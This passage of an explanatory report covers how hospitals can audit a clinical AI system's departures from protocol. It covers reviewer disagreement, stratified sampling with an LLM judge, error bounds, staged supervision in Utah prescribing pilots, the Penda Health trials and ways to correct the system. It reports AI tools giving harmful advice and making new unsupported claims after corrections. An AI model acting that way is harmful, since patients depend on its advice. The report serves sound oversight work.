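When reviewers disagree, the first step is to check whether they are missing information. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better case files should prevent some disagreements, but probably not most, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

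The hospital should settle any disagreement about facts or about how to use the form. If one reviewer has misread the creatinine clearance as 82, for example, the coordinator can supply the correct value. The hospital should record the disagreement as a finding when the reviewers have the same facts, understand the form and still differ for reasons that each can defend.

Route A could easily produce such a split. One reviewer may accept the age-adjusted cut-off at a clearance of 28, while another refuses to rely on a cut-off that nobody has tested in such patients. A senior physician could choose between them, but recording only "valid" would hide the open question. A more useful entry would be "valid alternative by two votes to one; reviewers disagreed about whether the cut-off applies at this level of kidney function." If the split keeps happening, the hospital may need a local policy for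 these patients.

A hospital can also show reviewers' disagreement in its summary figures. If reviewers unanimously call 12 of 100 deviations errors and are divided on another 9, the hospital can report an error rate between 12% and 21%.

Sometimes the hospital has to act even though the reviewers disagree. If one reviewer sees a credible risk of death, someone must decide whether to let the AI system keep making that choice. A senior physician can forbid Route A for patients with poor kidney function and leave the reviewers' disagreement on record.

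### When the AI system may be the better diagnostician

In Microsoft's comparison on difficult cases, the AI system found the diagnosis far more often than general physicians did, even when the physicians could use reference materials. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis might mark a good decision by the AI as an error because they do not understand it. Adding physicians will not help if they all miss the same diagnosis.

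A hospital can send each deviation to a specialist in the disease, whereas the physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working on difficult cases from many fields. Using specialists should help most with rare conditions. But a breathless patient may have a problem with the heart, lungs or kidneys, and few doctors are expert in all three. A future system may also outperform the specialists.

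Reviewers can also look things up. In Microsoft's study, physicians with reference materials did better than those without, but they still found less than half as many diagnoses as the AI system. Reading the original study would help a reviewer judge Route A, but the reviewer would not learn from it what to do for a patient the study excluded.

Later test results can help more. A doctor who would never have suspected a clot can still accept that a CT scan found one. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist used long-term follow-up to settle uncertain diagnoses in patients who had fainted. When reviewers judge a single deviation, however, later results can cause hindsight bias, and they may not exist if nobody ordered the test. They also show whether the diagnosis was right, which is different from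 whether the decision was defensible.

Follow-up is more convincing when it covers many patients. If a system sent several hundred similar patients home and almost none turned out to have a clot, that would be strong evidence for its approach, even if reviewers had disliked its reasoning. Righini and colleagues tested the age-adjusted cut-off in a similar way.

Checking an argument is also often easier than producing it. A physician who would not have thought of an age-adjusted cut-off can confirm that 10 × 72 is 720 and look up which patients the study included. This works only if the system gives reasons the physician can check. It helps less with omissions, since the reviewer has to notice, for example, that nobody ordered an electrocardiogram. The kappa of 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error suggests that checking is often hard too.

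None of these replies covers a correct decision based on a pattern that no physician can verify. The form should let reviewers answer "cannot assess", and the hospital should not classify such a deviation as valid or as an error until it has follow-up data from similar patients.

A system that is better on average will still make mistakes that physicians can catch. In the K Health study, physicians sometimes did better than the AI because the patient's account had changed between the chat and the video visit, or because the physician could see something on video that the chat had missed.

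UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But deciding what to do next also means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they think doctors must remain accountable for that choice. They argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, but that "someone must answer for that deviation."

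Parsons and Rodman add that this accountability is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. This is a good reason to keep a doctor responsible for each patient, but it does not show that a reviewing physician's verdict will be correct. It also applies more directly to the treating clinician, who has to face the patient if the decision goes badly. A reviewing physician may never meet the patient, so the hospital has to create some accountability, for example by having reviewers sign their verdicts and later showing them how the verdicts compared with follow-up data.

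## Deciding how many deviations to review

If a program flags 1,000 deviations and three physicians each spend 10 minutes rating every one, the review will take 500 hours in total. Reviewing a random sample of 180 would take 90 hours, but a sample is not enough for some deviations.

### When every deviation needs a physician

The severity of the possible harm matters most in deciding how many deviations to review. A sample can show how often a system makes errors, but it leaves most of the errors undiscovered. Physicians should therefore review every deviation that could kill or permanently injure the patient if it were wrong. A program cannot reliably assess harm in a particular case, but it can sort deviations by the kind of decision. For suspected pulmonary embolism, a hospital might have physicians review every early stop, including Routes A and C, but only a sample of the added blood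 tests.

Physicians should also review every deviation of a new kind, because they have no record of how often it goes wrong. The first time a system replaces a CT with a ventilation-perfusion scan, nobody at the hospital knows whether it does so only for patients with poor kidney function. After physicians have accepted 100 such substitutions, reviewing a sample is usually enough.

In the remaining cases, how many deviations to review depends on how often they occur. If a harmless kind of deviation occurs 30 times a month, reviewing only 10 saves little work and leaves the error rate almost unknown. A sample of 100 or 200 gives a useful estimate when the deviation occurs 1,000 times a month.

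Past reviews can show where a lighter check is reasonable. In the 2010 study by Persell and colleagues, as reported in Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, peer reviewers judged 614 medical reasons that doctors had recorded for not following a quality measure. They found 19 inappropriate, of which 17 concerned diabetes or coronary heart disease and only two were among the 336 reasons for preventive services. Persell and colleagues suggested that hospitals could skip peer review for measures where inappropriate reasons are rare. That may be sensible for doctors, whose habits change slowly, but a hospital should keep reviewing at least a small sample of an AI system's deviations because the system can change overnight when its developer updates the model.

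### Sorting with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is too unreliable to grade deviations, but it can sort them into groups for physicians to sample. For example, if the judge labels 200 of 1,000 deviations unsafe and 800 acceptable, physicians then review a random sample from each group.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed by physicians | 100 | 80 | 180 |
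| Errors found | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Share of the sample that were errors | 40% | 5% | 24% |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The physicians found 44 errors in 180 reviews, a rate of 24%. But they reviewed half of the "unsafe" group and only a tenth of the "acceptable" group, so the sample over-represents the "unsafe" group. To correct for this, the hospital applies each group's error rate to the whole group. That gives an estimated 80 errors among the 200 "unsafe" deviations and 40 among the 800 "acceptable" ones, for an overall error rate of 12%.

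The same calculation works for any number of groups:

error rate = Σ (N_g / N) × (e_g / n_g)

N is the total number of deviations and N_g is the number in group g. Physicians review n_g of those in group g and find e_g errors.

The judge's mistakes do not bias this estimate, because the physicians' ratings determine the error rate in each group. If the judge had sorted the deviations at random, both groups would have had an error rate of about 12%, and the weighted estimate would still have been right on average. A good judge helps the physicians find more errors in the same number of reviews. In a simple random sample of 180 deviations, they would have found about 22 errors, half as many as they found here.

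Chen and colleagues used this design to correct the judge's rates in their trajectory audit. The method works only if every deviation has a known chance of selection and the physicians do not see which group a case came from. If physicians review every deviation of a certain kind, such as the most dangerous ones, those deviations can form their own group, and their error count needs no scaling up.

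### How a small second sample adds uncertainty

Each error that the physicians find in the "acceptable" group counts as 10 errors in the estimate, and each one in the "unsafe" group counts as two. If they had found five errors instead of four among the 80 "acceptable" deviations they reviewed, the estimated error rate would have risen from 12% to 13%.

The standard error measures this uncertainty:

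standard error = √ Σ (N_g / N)² × (1 − n_g / N_g) × p_g (1 − p_g) / (n_g − 1)

Here p_g is the fraction of deviations sampled from group g that are errors. In the example, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 16%. The "acceptable" group accounts for 88% of the variance but contains only a third of the estimated errors.

The table shows what happens if physicians still review 100 "unsafe" deviations but change how many they review from the other group. The intervals are approximate, especially in the first row.

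| Reviewed from the "acceptable" group | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12% | 4% to 20% |
| 80 | 4 | 12% | 8% to 16% |
| 320 | 16 | 12% | 10% to 14% |

A sample of 20 could easily contain no errors. The estimate would then fall to 8%, and the formula would give an interval of about 7% to 9%, which is too narrow because the formula treats the second group's error rate as exactly zero. Up to 14% of that group, or 111 deviations, could still be errors.

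The most precise split of the 180 reviews would be about 65 from the "unsafe" group and 115 from the other. That would narrow the interval only slightly, from ±3.9 points to ±3.6, and the physicians would find about 32 errors instead of 44. A hospital that wants examples of errors to correct has good reason to keep the original split.

These intervals assume that the deviations are independent. A sample of 100 deviations from 20 patients contains less information than one from 100 patients, because one misreading of a record can cause several deviations. A hospital that samples complete runs, as Chen and colleagues did, should count patients, not deviations, when calculating the interval.

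### Decisions that raised no flag

Deviations that the judge calls acceptable are still flagged, but most of an AI system's decisions are not, and some of those unflagged decisions are also errors. The checker may have missed a deviation, or the rule may have been wrong for the patient. The system may also have overlooked something the rule doesn't cover, such as the 72-year-old's missing electrocardiogram.

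Suppose the 1,000 deviations came from 10,000 decisions, so 9,000 were not flagged. Physicians review a random 300 of these and find three errors, a rate of 1%. That implies about 90 errors among the unflagged decisions, compared with 120 among the flagged ones. The error rate across all decisions would be about 210 in 10,000, or 2.1%.

Three errors are too few for a precise figure, and the true number among the 9,000 could be anywhere from about 20 to 260. Even this rough estimate is useful, because without it a system that followed the rule rigidly would look safe because it raised few flags, even if the rule did not suit many patients.

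### What a clean run proves

Physicians may review a whole sample and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
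| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, a hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 100 decisions are errors. That rate might be acceptable for unnecessary blood tests but not for missed heart attacks.

The upper limit covers only errors that the physicians would recognise. If they notice 70% of errors and find none in 100 deviations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4.2%. The limit also describes the average patient in the sample. If physicians find no errors in 500 patients, only 10 of whom had poor kidney function, the upper limit is 0.6% for the whole group but 26% for patients with poor kidney function.

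### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah regulators use runs of reviewed cases to decide when an AI system can work with less supervision. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI system prescribes acne treatments. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and does not endorse the product.

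According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also describes the second stage as the next 500 patients or so.

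The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out somewhat stricter rules for such pilots. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if the physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to block the prescription or refer the patient to a clinician. In the next stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly after the system has issued them. Later, they audit at least 10% each month.

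A run of 100 patients is a small sample for testing these standards. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the system would just reach 95% agreement, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. The evidence on hard stops would be weaker still, because it comes only from patients who have one. If 10 patients had a hard stop and the system caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

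The chance that a fixed 10% audit will catch errors also depends heavily on volume. If the system treats 50 patients a month, physicians will check five. If 5% of its prescriptions were errors, all five would be correct about 77% of the time. With 1,000 patients a month, physicians would check 100, and the chance of seeing no errors would be below 1%. A minimum number of cases would protect patients better than a minimum percentage alone.

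Under Utah's earlier scheme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions from a list of common medicines. The parties signed it in October 2025. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. An LLM judge screens all conversations. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and with its refusals. The refusal figures could reveal patients who wrongly went without a medicine.

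The state later made the first stage stricter. Under the original plan, a total of 250 prescriptions was enough to advance. But the list contained nearly 200 medicines, so 250 prescriptions could have included only one or two for many of them. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and advancing still requires the state's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

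In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the scheme. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision and said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason not to stop an early pilot, but it depends on physicians continuing to check carefully after approving many correct renewals in a row.

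Early results were reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as minor to moderate at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

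A third company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first test about 13% of the time, so the larger second test is valuable.

All these tasks are much easier than open diagnosis. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, for adults without severe acne. An AI system working up a breathless patient has to cover many diseases and tests, and it can cause harm by overlooking one. A hundred acne cases reviewed without finding an error cover a large share of the situations Nolla's system will handle, but the same number of emergency cases may not include any patient with a torn aorta.

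Agreement thresholds also transfer poorly to diagnosis. The K Health system's advice fully matched the doctor's decision in only 57% of visits, so it would fail a 95% agreement test, yet reviewers considered 2.8% of its recommendations potentially harmful. A hospital should therefore base its threshold on the rate of errors rather than the rate of disagreements.

### When to restore full review

A clean record is evidence about one system, under one rule, in one population. Utah's pilots return to full physician review after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A hospital should also act on changes that could cause harm before anyone has been hurt:

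- **A new model version.** The old sample measured a different system. The log should record the model version for every decision, so that an update by the vendor does not go unnoticed.
- **A changed rule.** If the hospital adopts the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off, Route A stops being a deviation, and a system that still scans at 650 starts raising flags. The earlier error rate describes a different set of cases.
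- **A new patient group.** Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's service to patients aged 13 and over. Results from adults would be only indirect evidence about teenagers.
- **A rising deviation rate.** Software can count flags without any help from physicians, so this check costs almost nothing. If a system normally deviates in 100 of 1,000 decisions a month, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 80 and 120. A count above 130 calls for an explanation.

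A rise in deviations may be harmless, for example if more pneumonia cases in winter have changed the mix of patients. Physicians can find out by reviewing the new flags. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because the checker may have stopped reading part of the log.

When the system changes, physicians can limit full review to the decisions the change could affect. A new kidney-function exception affects only patients with poor kidney function, whereas a new model could affect every decision. Physicians should review as many cases from after the change as the hospital originally required before they return to sampling.

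## Review during live care and correcting the system

A reviewing physician can spend ten minutes on one deviation and refer a difficult case to a senior colleague, but a treating clinician may have about ten minutes for the whole visit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a median consultation length of 11 minutes in a Kenyan trial.

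The treating clinician has some advantages. They can examine the 72-year-old again, ask about last month's operation or phone radiology to find out when a scanner is free. But they know the advice came from an AI system, they usually decide alone, and they can't wait for follow-up data.

### What to check with a patient waiting

With so little time, the clinician should focus on which dangerous diagnosis has not been ruled out and whether there will be time to correct a mistake. Route B is quick to approve because the patient stays in the department until the ventilation-perfusion scan is done, and an inconclusive result still leaves time for a CT. Routes A and C end the work-up, so if either is wrong, nobody may find out until the patient collapses at home. A hospital could let the treating clinician approve substitutions like Route B without a second opinion, but require a second clinician's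 agreement before anyone discharges a patient whose work-up stopped early.

Software can check the facts beforehand and show the prescribed step, the AI system's step, its stated reason and the relevant test result on one screen. It should interrupt only for deviations that could cause serious harm, because busy teams ignore a lot of advice, as the trauma teams using TraumaFlow did.

The clinician can also type a one-line plan before the AI's advice appears. Judging by the trial by Everett and colleagues, this is unlikely to improve the decision, but it gives the hospital a record of the clinician's independent judgment.

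### Harmful advice accepted, good advice ignored

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice in routine care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024 the officers could click a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes in whole or in part. They also rated the advice as in line with local guidelines in all but 14 consultations, and so in at least 101 of the 115 where it was harmful.

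Clinicians also ignored good advice. The second row of the table covers consultations where the clinician's first notes contained a risk and the AI's advice could have reduced it.

| AI advice | Consultations | Clinician acted on it | Clinician did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 115 | 67 (58%) | 48 (42%) |
| Could have reduced a risk in the notes | 480 | 118 (25%) | 362 (75%) |

(The paper puts the 25% at 22%, apparently because it includes consultations in which the AI offered no useful guidance.)

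Clinicians may have seemed drawn to bad advice because they often left their notes unchanged, as they did in 62% of all consultations. When the researchers re-examined the harmful advice rated as a major concern, they found that most of it involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Such advice counts as reaching the final notes if the clinician does nothing. Leaving the notes alone could therefore produce both over-reliance (accepting bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice).

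The harm ratings are also uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and many of the 37 were judgment calls. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The later trial tested a new version of the tool, which checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Experts then reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (91.8%) and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

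Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) unjustified. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 involved following some or all of the advice, and at least 289 involved following only part of it. Accepting bad advice can explain few of the 716, since the experts doubted the advice in only 82 cases. A hospital that records only whether advice was accepted or rejected would miss many of these unjustified responses.

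The 71.6% may be too high because clinicians may have had good reasons that they never wrote down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. Reviewers of drug-quality measures had the same problem with unrecorded exceptions.

The tool also did not measurably improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, and reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

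Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer one should give less harmful advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it. The tool may also have caused some of the under-reliance, since Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in it when it suggested things that didn't fit local practice, such as unavailable drugs.

### When physicians leave out good advice

More training and more time do not remove the problem. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM project, in which specialists rated the possible actions in each case, also included a randomized study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

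Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Most conversations were short, averaging 1.8 messages per case, and longer ones did not produce better plans.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if physicians had added every GPT-5.4 suggestion to their own plans. The combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's alone, so each included useful things that the other missed.

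Clinicians still should not accept every suggestion. The scoring heavily penalised omissions, including patient advice and follow-up that a physician might consider too obvious to write down. In an emergency department, unlike in these outpatient cases, an extra test can also delay the one the patient needs. To make omissions deliberate, the screen could list each suggestion separately and prompt for a reason only when the clinician drops one that could matter, such as imaging for a suspected clot.

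### How cardiologists handle disagreement

Cardiologists seem to be less passive, or at least expect to be, when an AI system contradicts them. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, studied EchoGo Pro, software that looks for coronary artery disease in ultrasound images of the heart under stress. Among 854 patients, the software and the cardiologist agreed on 512 and disagreed on 113. The software rejected the scans of another 222 for poor image quality, and the cardiologist reached no conclusion on the remaining seven.

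When the software and the cardiologist both gave an answer, they agreed 82% of the time, but mostly that the patient was healthy. At least one found disease in 151 patients, and both found it in only 38. Kappa works out to about 0.30. Disagreements were more common in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The software uses only the images, whereas the cardiologist also knows the patient's history.

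The researchers separately asked 61 British cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. Most said they would order another test, ask a colleague or look again at the patient's records. On average, they wanted to be 69% confident that a patient had disease before ignoring an AI that found none, and 65% confident that a patient had no disease before ignoring an AI that found it.

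Taken literally, 65% confidence leaves a 35% chance of disease, which for the 72-year-old would be far above any reasonable threshold for a CT. The cardiologists probably did not mean these figures as probabilities, and their answers were about hypothetical cases. A hospital should therefore ask clinicians for the patient's chance of disease instead of their confidence, because they can compare that chance with a testing threshold.

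Ordering another test is often sensible, but it could become expensive if disagreements are frequent. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that one more false positive per 100 British stress scans would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations a year. Rechecking existing results costs much less and should usually come first.

### Legal pressure on the person deciding

Fear of a lawsuit can also push clinicians towards more testing. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment with mock jurors, apparently the one AJMC (2026) lists as a 2025 publication. The jurors considered cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both percentages were lower when the AI had agreed with the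 radiologist.

Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist after seeing the AI's error rate. That makes sense, because a doctor has good reason to doubt any one alarm from a system that raises many false ones. The jurors also knew that the patient had been harmed, so outcome bias probably made them judge the radiologist more harshly.

How a doctor uses the AI may also matter. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment with 282 participants that used a similar case and varied the radiologist's behaviour. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the workflow affected how liable the radiologist seemed. Bettelheim says double-checking the AI's results could lower the risk.

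In all of these cases, the AI found a disease the doctor had missed, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed an AI's advice to skip a test, as in Route A. A doctor who orders the CT anyway faces less legal risk over a missed clot, even if the scan does more harm than good on average. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

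English law gives doctors more freedom to reject AI advice than the mock verdicts suggest. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor who does not defer to a more accurate AI system is not automatically negligent. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The 1997 *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must have a logical basis. In Berz's view, doctors have a duty to rely on AI only if their institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information to judge its advice.

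*Bolitho* can also count against the doctor. If good evidence shows that an AI system catches dangerous clots that doctors miss, customary practice may no longer be a logical defence. English courts also expect clinicians to explain why they departed from an established protocol, and may infer a breach of duty if they don't. This applies both to a doctor who approves Route B and to one who rejects the AI's advice.

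The best protection is probably a short note written at the time. For Route B, it could read: "15:50. AI advised ventilation-perfusion scan instead of CT. Agreed: clearance 28, X-ray clear, scan booked for 17:00. CT if inconclusive." The hospital should keep the AI system's log with the note. Berz argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve information it controlled.

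### Telling the system what was wrong

A clinician who spots an error can reject the AI's decision and let it try again. Chen and colleagues tested whether this works in an oversight audit, separate from their trajectory audit. They took 150 cases in which a system had just made its first serious error and reran the next two checkpoints with different feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had not been accepted and asked it to reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, listed acceptable next steps and withdrew any false facts. Clinical raters judged the results without knowing which feedback the system had received.

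| Result | Bare rejection | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error fixed, and the next decision defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A "reject" button alone is a weak safeguard because the system repeated or kept its error about three times in four. The format of the correction made almost no difference. The same content written as ordinary prose fixed 72.6% of errors, so a clinician can type or dictate it.

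The new problems are more worrying. Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem. The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect the systems kept applying a correction after new results made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection.

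Unsupported claims can explain only part of the gap. If each affected case had about one new problem, they would account for roughly 4 of the 10.5 percentage points. The gap is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 points. Even so, a correction with content is clearly better than a bare rejection, provided someone checks what the system does next.

The clinician should also state when a correction stops applying. For Route C, they could write: "Do not stop here. Normal oxygen saturation does not exclude a clot, and the D-dimer is 650. Arrange imaging now, and choose the scan according to kidney function. Reassess when the scan is reported or the patient's condition changes." Without the last sentence, the system might keep requesting imaging after a clear scan.

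### Fixing the system for the next patient

A correction typed into one patient's case does not normally change how the system treats the next one. For that, developers have to find the source of the error, and different sources need different repairs:

| Source of the error | Repair |
|---|---|
| The system read an old creatinine result as current | Correct the link to the medical record |
| It did not know the hospital has no night-time ventilation-perfusion scans | Add the local fact to its instructions |
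| It treats normal oxygen saturation as excluding a clot | Change its instructions or training, and have code block discharge until a clinician confirms |
| The checker used an outdated rule | Correct the checker and leave the AI system alone |

The block in the third row is useful because it does not depend on the language model following its new instructions. It also gives developers time to work on a better fix.

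Developers should turn each confirmed error into a test case and add variants of it. For Route C, the variants might give the same patient a D-dimer of 900, low oxygen saturation, or a clear CT already on file. The last variant tests whether the system has just learned to order more scans.

Developers also need to rerun cases the system handled well. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 100 of them contain the same error. A repair that fixes 80% of those errors but spoils 1% of the other 9,900 decisions removes 80 errors and adds 99. Testing only the old errors would make this repair look like a success. If developers rerun 300 sound decisions and none gets worse, they can be fairly confident that the repair spoils no more than about 1% of sound decisions, but in this example a 1% rate would still add more errors than the repair removes.

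### Turning a valid alternative into a rule

If reviewers keep accepting the same deviation, the rule probably needs to change. An exception suits a deviation with a specific, recurring reason that software can find in the record. For Route B, it might look like this:

```
EXCEPTION to "prescribe CT" (local version 2, review after 12 months)

IF creatinine clearance < 30
AND chest X-ray is clear
AND a ventilation-perfusion scan is available within 4 hours
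AND the patient stays in the department until the result
-> accept a ventilation-perfusion scan instead of CT
```

Every condition comes from the reasons for accepting Route B, although the four-hour limit is only an example and the hospital's physicians would have to set the actual limit. If developers wrote only "ventilation-perfusion scan accepted instead of CT", they would turn a verdict about one patient into a general permission. The system could then choose the scan for someone with healthy kidneys and pneumonia, in whom the result would be harder to interpret. Nobody would notice, because the checker would no longer flag the choice. Physicians should keep sampling cases that use an exception, and a split verdict should not become an exception.

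When published evidence supports a deviation, a new version of the rule is appropriate. A large study and the 2026 American guideline both support Route A's age-adjusted cut-off. The hospital can adopt it for patients like those in the study, but not for the 72-year-old with a clearance of 28. Earlier verdicts should stay linked to the old version, so that nobody later mistakes a decision that was correct under one version for an error under the other.

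The hospital needs new evidence for patients with poor kidney function. It could keep imaging all of them and record how many clots the age-adjusted cut-off would have missed, so no patient would go without a scan for the sake of the study. If 150 such patients had no clot, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 2%. If one had a clot, the study would need about 240 patients to reach the same limit. Few hospitals see that many quickly, so several would have to cooperate.

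A randomized trial of patients' outcomes is much harder. Simulations after the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of one cut-off is more realistic than a trial of whether an AI system's deviations are beneficial in general.

### Reviewing rules instead of single cases

Physicians could also review a pattern of decisions once, instead of judging every case that follows it. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, propose this for donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors are never transplanted. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while they look for a recipient. They can skip patients to place a kidney faster, but that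 is unfair to those patients.

The proposed system estimates the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping to the order risks wasting the kidney, at an expected cost of 1 − p. Skipping the order may pass people over unnecessarily, at an expected cost of β × p, where β is how bad this is compared with a wasted kidney. The two costs are equal when:

p = 1 / (1 + β)

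The researchers set β at 0.5, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. Two models, both made of readable if-then rules, estimate p with a 99% confidence interval. A model recommends an action only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. The system defers if neither model recommends an action or if they recommend opposite actions. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, it deferred on 6.5% and recommended an action for the rest.

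The settled cases depended on only 113 rules, so experts could check the rules instead of thousands of kidneys. The rules need checking because the models learned from past decisions, which may have been wrong. As a demonstration, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with published research. It recommended keeping 62 ("decide"), sending 43 to physicians ("defer") and considering the opposite action for eight ("deviate"). Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better after transplant than past refusals imply.

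This audit shows that the method is workable, but it does not establish that the eight changes are right. The agent chose its own literature and developed its own criteria, and the researchers had told it to prioritise rules that might undervalue kidneys with acute injury. No panel of physicians checked its conclusions.

A hospital can apply the same test to Route A. For patients who avoid a CT scan because of the age-adjusted cut-off, the confidence interval for the clot rate includes the illustrative testing threshold. Software should therefore not adopt that cut-off on its own, but physicians can still adopt it after weighing the rest of the evidence, as the guideline's panel did.

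Grouping deviations by pattern could give a hospital a list like this:

| Pattern | Decision about the pattern |
|---|---|
| Ventilation-perfusion scan instead of CT, with low clearance, a clear X-ray and the patient kept in the department | Accept, and review a sample |
| Stop below the age-adjusted cut-off, with low clearance | Send every case to a physician |
| Stop because oxygen saturation is normal | Block, and correct the system |

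The main difficulty is that a language model's rules aren't written down as the kidney models' are. Reviewers have to infer its patterns from its orders and stated reasons, and a pattern may not hold in the next case. Grouping also matters, because a program that grouped deviations by orders alone would put Routes A and C under one pattern, and accepting Route A would then mean accepting Route C.
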